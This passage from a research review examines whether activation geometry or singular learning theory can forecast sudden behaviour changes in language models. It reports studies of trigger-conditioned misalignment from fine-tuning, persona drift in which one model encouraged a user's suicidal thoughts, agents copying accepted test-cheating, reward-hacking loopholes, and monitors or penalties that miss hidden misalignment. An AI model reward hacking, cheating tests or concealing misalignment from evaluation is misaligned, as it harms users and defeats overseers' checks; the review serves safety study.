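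The two studies also measured activations at different positions. Park and colleagues used the weekday tokens themselves, while David and Fomin used the last token before the answer. When David and Fomin checked several positions in the same sentence, the activations at the day token still followed the ordinary weekday order, while those at the end followed the new order. A monitor could therefore report either order, depending on which token it reads.

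To test causation, they replaced one day's activation with another's in the middle of the network. Gemma always answered with the day after the replacement, following the prompt's order if it gave one and the ordinary order otherwise. So the model uses the day's identity at that point and applies whichever order is in force. As David and Fomin note, this doesn't show that the model uses the ring to compute the next day. It might instead look up the next day in the prompt, where the rule lists it.

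A model may also form a clean ring without being able to use it. Gemma answered one-step questions perfectly, but when it had to answer immediately, it averaged only 57 per cent on questions of one to six steps. The ring was present for every number of steps, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. When prompted to work through the steps one at a time, Gemma got every question right. Smaller models were less likely to adopt the new order. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen kept the ordinary ring, and Llama 3.1 8B formed no clear ring in the new order.

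### Shapes that models form but struggle to use

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) show the clearest separation between geometry and behaviour in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They gave random walks to three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B in two formats. In one, the walk was part of the model's own reply, which it only had to continue. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, so a few formatting tokens separated it from the model's prediction.

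The activations took the graph's shape about as well in the user's message as in the model's own reply, if anything slightly better. The models reliably named a valid neighbour when they continued their own reply but struggled after a user's message, and longer walks didn't help. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert when a probe can read it but it doesn't affect the response.

The models then had to apply a rule to the graph, such as naming the word two squares below a given one. On the four-by-four grid, they got about 40 per cent right at best. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some got over 75 per cent. The models could learn the rule from examples, but had trouble combining it with positions they had picked up from the walk. In this task the difficulty did show in the geometry, with the words' representations forming a less clear grid in the examples than in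 the walk.

Writing out intermediate steps helped somewhat. The 2025 reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids.

### Changing judgements about a story

*Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary prose instead of artificial material like grids and scrambled weeks. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct short stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or angry the story was. They also ran the stories through the model without the questions and trained linear probes on the layer 9 activations to predict the ratings. On new stories, the probes had a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

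The researchers made one map of six emotions from the ratings and another from the activations. Distances between emotions on the two maps correlated at 0.92. As a story progressed, its position moved fairly smoothly across each map, for example towards sadness when the hero fell into a hole and back after a rescue.

The maps also helped explain the side effects of steering. Pushing the model towards sadness raised its ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Distance on the map correlated with the size of such effects at 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for genres, so it helps predict which other judgements an intervention will disturb. But this map was based on ratings, so the result doesn't show that activations add anything to behavioural tests. The probes predict the rating at the current sentence, not at a later one.

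### Geometry as a warning sign

An alarm based on geometry could both raise false alarms and miss real changes. In the experiments of Lepori and colleagues, the graph's shape appeared in the activations even when the models couldn't use it, so an alarm triggered by that shape would have gone off without any change in behaviour. An alarm based on straightening would miss much of what happens in few-shot prompts.

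Monitoring also requires knowing which shape to look for. Park and colleagues could compute the energy because they had drawn the graph themselves. Nobody has a comparable graph for a prompt that gradually pushes a model towards a harmful persona. A general measure such as straightness can be computed without one, but it doesn't show what the new behaviour will be.

Even on the grid, where the geometry changes first, the warning may come too late to be useful. An observer can recognise an energy minimum only after the energy has stopped falling, and by then accuracy may already be climbing. Accuracy also rises slowly before the kink, so the log-odds of valid neighbours might give the same warning without access to activations, though Park and colleagues did not compare the two signals.

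Stronger geometry sometimes accompanies success. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), a probe for a hidden context scored 0.79 in sessions where the model inferred that context and 0.76 in sessions where it didn't. That gap is too small to reveal much about any single session. Geometry looks more promising as an advance signal during training. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), a measure of how many dimensions the representations occupy collapsed before the model acquired the ability in all eight hard cases. The model's weights were changing during that process, so the result doesn't carry over to a fixed model reading a longer prompt.

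To test the alarm fairly on fixed models, researchers would set its threshold on some graphs and prompt formats, then apply it to others, including prompts where no switch occurs. The alarm would also have to predict switches better than a forecast based on the log-odds. The two formats used by Lepori and colleagues would be a good first case, because an alarm that responds only to the graph's shape would go off in both formats but be correct in only one.

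## Context-dependent switches in fine-tuned and deployed models

Most tests so far used purpose-built tasks, such as word grids and lists of numbers, in which researchers could lengthen the context step by step. Studies of fine-tuned models and commercial assistants are closer to real use, but they usually compare only two settings. This can show that the setting matters, but not whether the behaviour jumped or its log-odds rose steadily between the two.

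### Misalignment that needs a cue

Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that seemed to have escaped this effect. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes; 20 per cent were for fish or seafood and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions and did as well as the original on a test of truthfulness.

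The result changed when the questions mentioned the sea. The model gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. It gave misaligned answers 4.3 per cent of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. Owain Evans, who leads the group behind the study, told Qureshi (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the model might, for example, suggest stealing cargo from ships.

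The behaviour remained rare even for the fishing trip, where over 90 per cent of the answers were still acceptable. The change may also be gradual, because the true rate for the road trip could be 0.5 per cent, which a sample of 100 answers per question can easily miss. Going from 0.5 to 8.7 per cent raises the log-odds by 2.9, and questions that mention the sea only in passing might have rates anywhere in between.

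A stronger cue had a larger effect. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then added a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) telling the model to format its answers as a Python string. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers 31 per cent of the time with this prompt and at most about 2 per cent of the time without it. On some questions, misalignment appeared abruptly once the share of insecure code passed a threshold. Because each share requires a separately trained model, this threshold is in the training data rather than in the context.

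The researchers knew what the training data contained, so they could guess which cues to try. Other cues surprised them. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues had reported "weird generalisation", in which a model infers a broad identity from narrow facts. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless biographical answers that matched Adolf Hitler, together with 3,000 ordinary examples. As Dubiński and colleagues describe, all 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. The model acted normally in most contexts, but took on the persona, including its politics, when a question used that format. (Facts in a prompt can produce the same persona without fine-tuning, as Berczi and colleagues found.)

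Dubiński and colleagues tried to prevent this with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the unwanted behaviour seem appropriate. Their instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With the format but no system prompt, seven of the ten models claimed to be Hitler in at most 1 per cent of answers, compared with 31 per cent for models trained without the instruction. When the instruction was present again, the rate was close to 100 per cent. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed the identity and others did so up to 90 per cent of the time. These models differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, so a developer could not have predicted which would switch even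 with complete knowledge of the training data.

### Questions with similar representations

Harmless training data can have a similar effect. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on 1,000 exchanges in which keeping or sharing data was good advice, such as retaining research data so that others can reproduce a result. They then asked the models about cases where the same advice would violate privacy, such as handling a mobile app's user data. The share of misaligned answers rose from between 0.2 and 2.4 per cent, depending on the model, to between 12 and 31 per cent. Scores on general safety tests changed little.

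This team also found that, before fine-tuning, the activations for research questions and privacy questions were almost as similar to each other as those for two research questions. Fine-tuning then moved both groups in similar directions. A linear layer shows why this might happen. If the layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$, changing $W$ by $\Delta W$ moves the output by $h\,\Delta W$, so similar inputs move in similar ways. Adding the average shift for research questions to the original model's activations for privacy questions produced misaligned answers more often than adding a random vector did.

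Since the similarity exists before fine-tuning, developers might be able to use it to predict where a behaviour will spread. The experiment doesn't test this, because the researchers deliberately worded the privacy questions to resemble the training questions. A fair test would rank many unrelated subjects by their similarity to the training data, then check whether the behaviour spreads in that order.

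Bakman and colleagues also made the two groups less similar during fine-tuning by subtracting the average activation for privacy questions. Misalignment fell in most settings, as their explanation predicts. But the models also learned the training answers less well, with an average final loss of 1.32 instead of 0.94, which could account for some of the drop in misalignment.

They repeated the experiment with gender equality and physical safety, and the directions separating misaligned from aligned answers were almost perpendicular across the three subjects. A monitor that tracks a single "misalignment" direction found in one subject would probably miss misaligned answers in the other two.

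### Predicting how far a learned behaviour spreads

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, came closer to forecasting behaviour from internal geometry. They propose that a language model's default persona, the helpful assistant, still influences its behaviour when a system prompt calls for another persona. Training that changes the default persona should therefore affect behaviour under every prompt, while the effects of training under a persona very different from the default should mostly be limited to that persona.

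One study fine-tuned two small models to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or writing code that passes the given tests without solving the problem. It trained each behaviour under 15 system prompts, giving 120 fine-tuned models. It defined a model's narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus the average rate under the other prompts.

To measure how far a prompt $s$ is from the default $s_0$, they ran the original model on 10,000 web texts with each prompt and averaged the activations at the last input token. If the averages are $\mu(s)$ and $\mu(s_0)$, the distance is

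$$d = 1 - \cos\big(\mu(s),\, \mu(s_0)\big),$$

averaged over several middle layers. A larger distance went with greater narrowness. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. (The paper's abstract mentions similarity instead of distance, which reverses the relationship.)

Zhao and colleagues measured the distance before any fine-tuning, so this is a real prediction from activations. It predicts how far a behaviour will spread, but not the point at which a prompt will trigger it. The researchers recommend it only for ranking prompts, and a correlation of 0.72 leaves about half of the variation unexplained. They also tested only fixed system prompts, while a context in ordinary use may build up over a long conversation.

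An intervention supports the idea that distance matters. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no prompt, which reduced the distance from 0.022 to 0.001. They then trained it to cheat on coding tests under the same prompt. Cheating was 18.5 percentage points more common under that prompt than elsewhere when they skipped the first step, but equally common when they included it.

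The theory also suggests a way to keep a behaviour from spreading. While training the model $f_\theta$ under one prompt, Zhao and colleagues penalise any change from the original model $f_0$ under the default prompt:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big).$$

When Qwen3-4B was trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty reduced the share of answers mentioning goblins under other prompts from 39 to 4.5 per cent. Under the training prompt, the share rose slightly, from 56 to 61 per cent.

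Zhao and colleagues used a version of the same penalty in reinforcement learning, where the model earns rewards for results instead of copying examples. The coding task had a loophole that let the model pass by supplying its own test. Without the penalty, the model exploited this loophole in 42 to 55 per cent of answers, depending on the prompt. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2 per cent under each of the four prompts tested, including the training prompt. Accuracy was about the same. They suggest that the penalty kept the model from trying the loophole often enough to be rewarded for it.

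When the training examples are harmful, however, the penalty can hide the resulting misalignment. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained without the penalty on risky financial advice, under a prompt containing an arbitrary session number, 57 per cent of its answers to general questions were misaligned when the prompt contained that number, and 49 per cent were misaligned under other prompts. With the penalty, the rates were 69 and 3 per cent. A standard test would easily have detected the misalignment in the first model but might have missed it in the second, which is conditionally misaligned in the same way as the models trained on seafood recipes.

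### Beliefs that change as text accumulates

Widely used models can also change their answers without any fine-tuning. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, had them debate or read, and asked again. GPT-5 changed 54.7 per cent of its stated positions after ten rounds of discussion with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions. Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its positions on political questions after reading long political texts.

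Each position was a choice between two statements, so a small move across the middle counted as much as a complete reversal. When the researchers instead asked for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5's answers moved an average of 29 points away from its original side, which is also a substantial change.

This study tested more than two amounts of context. When one model tried to persuade another over two to ten rounds, most of the change in stated positions came early, while the choice of actions in practical tasks kept changing for longer. In the reading test, which used 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens, conservative texts generally had more effect the more the model read, whereas progressive texts usually had their effect early or not at all. These results are proportions calculated over many questions, so a steady rise could still hide abrupt reversals on individual questions.

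The direction of the shift was easy to foresee because the models tended to move towards the politics of what they read. It was harder to tell which passages caused it. In a smaller test with ten political topics, Geng and colleagues hid the 200 sentences most closely related to each topic. Grok 4 still changed 90 per cent of its positions after reading conservative texts, the same share as with the full texts. Screening a document for passages on a sensitive topic would not have prevented the shift. The researchers leave the study of the models' internal representations to future work.

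### Drift from the assistant persona

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked activations through whole conversations. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 275 characters, including consultants and ghosts. They averaged the activations for each character, then subtracted the mean of these averages from the average for the model's default behaviour. This gives a direction called the Assistant Axis, and an activation's position along it measures how closely the model resembles its default.

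The team then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user. Activations stayed close to the assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing. They moved away when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own awareness. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a distressed user's thoughts of suicide.

The gradual movement in the average over 100 conversations doesn't mean that the model slowly slips out of character. In a regression, the text of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position, though they note that the message itself depends on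 the conversation so far. The user's words alone might therefore provide much of the warning.

In another conversation, the change reversed. When told to play a broker of inside information, Qwen 3 32B began giving unethical advice, and its activations moved away from the assistant end. Ordinary requests for explanations brought them back. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, the model refused in half of the repeated runs, so it was near a transition point, which a single run would not have revealed. Its recovery also suggests that it had not become locked into the new persona.

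The researchers also tested whether a model's position on the axis predicts harmful answers. They had the model answer an innocuous question in a given role, recorded its position, and then asked a harmful question. Across roles and opening questions, the position correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52. Replies at the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. The position was less informative away from that end. For example, angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but demons gave more harmful answers.

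To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues imposed a minimum position $\tau$ on the axis. If $v$ is a vector of length 1 along the axis, they change each activation $h$ to

$$h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0).$$

An activation with $h \cdot v = 2$ and $\tau = 5$, for example, moves 3 units towards the assistant end, while one already above 5 stays where it is. In two of the models, this method cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent with no overall loss on tests of ability. An activation's position along $v$ therefore affects behaviour, but about two-fifths of the harmful answers remained. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) reports that two edits to the stored information that attention uses had similar effects on the model's representations but different effects on how strongly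 its wording expressed the persona, so similar changes in representation may not produce similar changes in behaviour.

### Cheating among agents

Agents are models that use tools and work through a task in several steps, often alongside other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Agents also received instructions to report a task they could not complete and not to write code just to satisfy the test.

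Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work. Part of this gap may come from the problems themselves, because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat is likely to tempt its teammates too. Vaid removed this difficulty in later experiments by planting the cheats, and varied how many the agent could see:

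| Accepted cheats in view | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Most of the change comes with the first cheat. For GPT-4.1, it raises the log-odds by 4.1, and the next two together add only 0.9. This is about as sharp as the change could be, because examples can only be added one at a time.

Some changes to the wording around the cheat produced intermediate rates of cheating. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, where the cheat had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning from an honest teammate, 12 of 80 with one warning and 2 of 80 with two. The first warning lowered the log-odds of cheating by 2.9 and the second by a further 1.9, so the response to warnings is more gradual than it appears from the percentages,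 which fall mostly after the first warning.

Even on a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent if they had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. The effect therefore persists mostly through what remains in the conversation, as expected of a model with fixed weights.

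In networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, cheating grew over several rounds rather than all at once. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. On the second, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so a planted cheat does not always spread.

Vaid examined activations in only one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, using a probe for statements that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (being told that cheating is permitted), agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The confidence intervals overlap considerably, and Vaid did not use the probe to predict which agents would cheat.

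Vaid based the forecasts in this study on behaviour, recording a predicted range for each hypothesis before each experiment and setting sample sizes using rates from earlier experiments. Such rates may not carry over to other models. When it could see an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, unlike any of the OpenAI models tested. But in another 2026 study that Vaid cites, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

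## The space of learned solutions and transitions during training

Fine-tuned models that differ only in their random seeds can respond differently to the same system prompt because training led them to different solutions. Researchers use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, to try to work out which solutions training is most likely to reach and when that changes. If the theory applied to real training runs, developers could foresee some behaviour switches by comparing the solutions.

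### Loss landscapes and free directions

Researchers picture training as a walk downhill through a landscape, where the height at each setting of the weights is the training error, or loss. A basin is a low region surrounded by higher ground. Its floor is usually an extended region rather than a single point, because many different settings of the weights produce the same outputs.

Even a model with two weights can fit its training data perfectly in many ways that give different predictions on new inputs. Suppose a model predicts $ux_1 + vx_2$, and every training example has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and a correct answer of 1. The loss is $(u + v - 1)^2$, so every pair $(u, v)$ on the line $u + v = 1$ fits perfectly, including $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(3, -2)$. On a new input with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the first pair predicts 0.5 and the second predicts 3.

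Researchers call this freedom degeneracy, and the learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures it. The volume of weight settings in a basin whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. For one weight with loss $w^2$, the allowed range has length $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda = \tfrac12$. A loss of $w^4$ gives $\tfrac14$, and a weight with no effect adds nothing. In the two-weight model, the allowed settings form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is $\tfrac12$ instead of the 1 that two fully determined weights would give. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes $\lambda$ as the number of extra bits needed to specify weights whose loss is twice as close to the minimum. A solution with a low $\lambda$ is simple in the sense that it needs few precise settings.

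### Free energy and a worked switch

Singular learning theory treats learning as Bayesian inference. After $n$ data points, each setting of the weights has a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{-nL}$, where $L$ is its average loss. Settings whose loss is much more than $1/n$ above the basin's minimum become negligible, and the volume of the rest is roughly proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. The basin's total probability is therefore proportional to about $e^{-nL}\,n^{-\lambda}$. The negative logarithm of this quantity is the free energy,

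$$F(n) \approx nL + \lambda \log n,$$

and the basin with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

A simple solution might have a loss of 0.10 and $\lambda = 5$, and a complex one a loss of 0.09 and $\lambda = 20$. The simple solution is favoured at first because $15 \log n$ is larger than $0.01n$. The complex solution becomes favoured when $n/\log n$ exceeds 1,500, near $n = 14{,}400$.

| Data points | Free energy, simple | Free energy, complex | Probability of the complex solution |
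|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 228.2 | almost 0 |
| 10,000 | 1,046.1 | 1,084.2 | almost 0 |
| 14,000 | 1,447.7 | 1,450.9 | 4% |
| 14,358 | 1,483.7 | 1,483.7 | 50% |
| 15,000 | 1,548.1 | 1,542.3 | 99.7% |

The probability of the complex solution climbs from 10 to 90 per cent over only about 490 data points, although neither solution changes. The two losses and the two coefficients are enough to calculate the switch in advance. Extrapolating from the early odds would not work, because the log-odds of the complex solution, $0.01n - 15\log n$, fall until $n = 1{,}500$ and then rise.

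Such a forecast needs accurate measurements. If the difference in loss were 0.009 or 0.011 instead of 0.010, the switch would move to about 16,100 or 12,900 data points. The formula also leaves out smaller terms, and if these differed by 10 between the solutions, the switch would move by about 1,100 data points. Measuring $L$ and $\lambda$ also requires having the solution, which is a greater difficulty because before a switch nobody has the one that training will reach next.

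If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower $\lambda$ is more probable at every large $n$, by odds of about $n^{\Delta\lambda}$ to 1. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety problem that could arise when the losses differ. The complex solution could be the behaviour that developers intended, and the simple one a shortcut that satisfies most of the training examples. Inference would then favour the shortcut until there were enough data, even though the data specified the intended behaviour perfectly.

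### When gradient descent makes the move

Real networks learn by gradient descent, which takes small steps downhill on the loss, rather than by Bayesian inference. Wang and Murfet call it a hypothesis, not a theorem, that gradient descent finds the solutions Bayesian inference prefers. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) warn against treating the dataset size $n$ as training time, since a network can switch solutions while its dataset stays the same.

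Grokking is the best-known case. A network fits its training data early, does badly on test data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. Cullen and colleagues studied it in small networks that add numbers modulo a prime $p$. For a network with $K$ hidden units that is not too wide, they derived

$$\lambda = \frac{K(3p - 1)}{2}.$$

With $p = 7$ and $K = 10$, the network has 210 weights, so $\lambda$ would be 105 if the data determined them all. The formula gives 100, because each unit's input and output weights can be rescaled in opposite directions without changing what the unit computes. Under some further conditions, a solution that needs only four distinct units has a $\lambda$ of 40.

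On this account, a network groks when it moves from a memorising basin with a high $\lambda$ to a generalising basin with a lower one. Both basins have almost no training loss, so the theory favours the generalising one from the start. It predicts where training should end up but not the length of the delay, which depends on the details of gradient descent. Estimates of $\lambda$ made from the training data, without any test data, tracked the onset of generalisation, although this is a weaker result than predicting it.

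The coefficient can also rise. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe transformers that learned regression from examples in their prompts. Training first approached a general solution with a low $\lambda$, then settled on a memorising solution with a higher one, moving from simple to complex as in the worked example. In reinforcement learning, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) associates transitions with a rapid rise in the estimated $\lambda$ and an equally 	abrupt fall in regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. A sudden change in $\lambda$ may therefore indicate a transition, but its direction does not show whether the new solution generalises better.

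Abrupt learning doesn't require competing basins at all. Barez and colleagues point to work on deep linear networks, which learn different patterns in the data at different rates. In the smallest such network, the output is $s x$, where $s$ is the product of two weights and the correct value is $a$. If both weights start equal and small, gradient descent gives

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2s(a - s).$$

For $a = 1$ and a starting value of 0.001, $s$ rises from 10 to 90 per cent of its final value between times 2.4 and 4.6. Starting from 0.000001 delays the rise to between times 5.8 and 8.0, but it takes just as long. In both cases $\log\frac{s}{a-s}$ increases linearly with time, so the jump is easy to predict by tracking this quantity.

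A jump in performance also doesn't mean that any part of the network changed suddenly. Barez and colleagues note that every component may change gradually while the test loss falls sharply, so knowing when a transition happens doesn't identify its cause. In a transformer with 3.6 million parameters that learned Shakespeare letter by letter, Hong and Hong found a transition from fragments to coherent words in the vocabulary statistics but not in the loss curve. Counting whole words can create such a jump by itself, as can scoring whole answers.

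### From trained weights to new prompts

Free energy is a way to compare different weights on the same data. A context switch keeps the weights and changes the input, so the 14,400 data points in the worked example do not correspond to a prompt length. $\lambda$ also predicts little about how a model responds to new inputs. In the two-weight model, $\lambda$ is ½ everywhere on the line, but as $x_2$ falls from 1 to 0, the output rises from 1 to 3 for the weights $(3, -2)$ and falls from 1 to 0.5 for $(0.5, 0.5)$.

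The free directions may be more informative. A direction is free if moving the weights along it doesn't change the outputs on the training data, but it can still change the answer to a new prompt. Researchers could sample nearby weights that fit the training data equally well and run the new prompt on each sample. If the answers varied widely, the training data did not determine the answer. This test would identify risky prompts, but it would not show where behaviour switches as a context grows longer, and it can only assess prompts that researchers think to try.

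*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives a more exact link between weight changes and activation edits. For a given input, changing the weights of one component, such as an attention head, produces exactly the same predictions as inserting the component's altered output into the unchanged network. A component whose output strongly affects later layers will therefore be sensitive to both. A new prompt also changes a component's activations, but it can do so in ways that no small change to the weights would reproduce.

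The belief model for persona prompts and the free-energy formula both describe log-odds that shift as evidence accumulates. In the belief model, however, evidence is measured by the number of examples in the prompt, and the constants are specific to a particular trained model. Singular learning theory gives no way to calculate those constants.

### Measuring the learning coefficient in a language model

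To estimate $\lambda$ for trained weights $w^*$, researchers let the weights wander nearby and measure how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\big).$$

The factor $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling avoids high losses. For a single weight with loss $w^2$, the average rise in loss is $1/(2n\beta)$, which gives the correct value of ½. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) explains the use of such estimates on ordinary networks by treating the neighbourhood of each point along a training run as its own small Bayesian model.

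The sampling can go wrong in large networks. When Ji and colleagues applied the usual method to Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, it moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the result described a different model. Pulling the weights toward their original values strongly enough to keep them close made the estimate depend almost entirely on that pull. Ji and colleagues therefore used much smaller perturbations, which left the predictions almost unchanged.

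They compared this geometry with a mechanism they had identified separately. The model's task was to close nested brackets correctly, and 26 of its 144 components formed the relevant circuit. Removing the information about open brackets from the components that store it cut accuracy from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, while removing random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect.

In the final model, the ranking of all 144 components by estimated $\lambda$ had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by the effect of switching them off. On natural text containing brackets, the correlation was only 0.16. Across 154 saved stages of training, changes in a component's effect had a correlation of 0.51 with changes in its Fisher trace, a measure of how strongly small weight changes alter the predictions. Replacing the component's own effect with the median effect of all components gave almost the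 same correlation, 0.50, so much of the relationship was a trend shared by the whole model.

The number of directions that the data constrain was more specific to each component. Changes in this number correlated at 0.47 with changes in effect for components outside the circuit, but only at 0.09 for those inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components grew stronger along directions that were already constrained. The count would have missed much of the circuit's growth. All these correlations also compare changes that happen together, so they don't show that the geometry changes first.

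### Susceptibilities

A developer may also want to know how a model would change if its training data did. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, borrow an idea from physics, where a susceptibility measures how much a material responds to a weak external field. They mix a small fraction $h$ of new data into the training data. The quantity they track, $\phi$, is the rise in loss when only one component's weights vary. The susceptibility is

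$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial \langle\phi\rangle}{\partial h} = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\ \Delta L),$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over nearby weights and $\Delta L$ is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. The covariance form removes the need to retrain anything. If the weight changes that raise the overall loss also make a particular token less likely, the component probably helps to predict that token, and the susceptibility is negative. A positive value suggests that the component suppresses it.

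Baker and colleagues calculated these values for every attention head in a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters. The main pattern was common to all heads and separated the starts of words from their ends. In all four training runs, the second pattern separated the heads of the induction circuit, which copies earlier text, from the other heads. It accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in each layer, so someone who did not already know about the circuit might have overlooked this pattern.

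Wang and Murfet reverse the calculation to choose training data that produce a desired solution. By giving some tokens more or less weight, they sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit. They also trained transformers to classify strings of parentheses, using data that two rules fit perfectly. One rule requires the parentheses to nest correctly, while the other requires only equal numbers of each kind and so accepts the string ")(". Wang and Murfet estimated how each training string affects the $\lambda$ of each solution and changed the data to make the unwanted solution more complex. After retraining, the proportion of models that followed each rule shifted as intended.

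This is among the better evidence that the theory applies to gradient descent, because the theory predicted the effect of an intervention. But it provides little evidence about sudden jumps, because a susceptibility describes the response to a small change in the data, and the sampling stays close to one set of weights. If a distant basin were about to become more probable, as in the worked example at 14,000 data points, the samples would contain no sign of it.

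### Separate basins, different rules

Comparing whole models can reveal such distant basins. The simplest method is to mix the weights of two trained models, $\theta_\alpha = \alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B$, and measure the loss along the way. The barrier between them is

$$\max_{\alpha}\ \big[\mathcal{L}(\theta_\alpha) - \alpha\mathcal{L}(\theta_A) - (1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big].$$

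In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) applied this to copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. The copies differed only in the order of the training data and the initial weights of the final classifier. In one task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" does not, even though it contains much the same words.

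The models performed similarly on familiar data but fell into two clusters, with low barriers inside each and high barriers between them. On test sentences designed to expose shortcuts, models in one cluster tended to rely on shared words regardless of order, while models in the other were sensitive to grammatical structure but used other shortcuts. A second task, recognising paraphrased questions, also produced clusters that predicted how models handled rearranged words.

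Juneja and colleagues calculated the barriers using only familiar data, so the solution space here contains information about behaviour on new data. The sharpness of each model's minimum predicted that behaviour much less well. This result doesn't count directly against singular learning theory, because sharpness depends on how the weights are parameterised and so isn't the same as $\lambda$.

Two models can behave identically and still have a barrier between them. A model that outputs $abx$ computes the same function with $a = b = 1$ and with $a = b = -1$, but at the halfway point, $a = b = 0$, it always outputs zero. Such barriers are less likely in the BERT experiments because the models shared starting weights. The two clusters also differed somewhat in accuracy on familiar data, so ordinary validation scores might have provided some of the same information.

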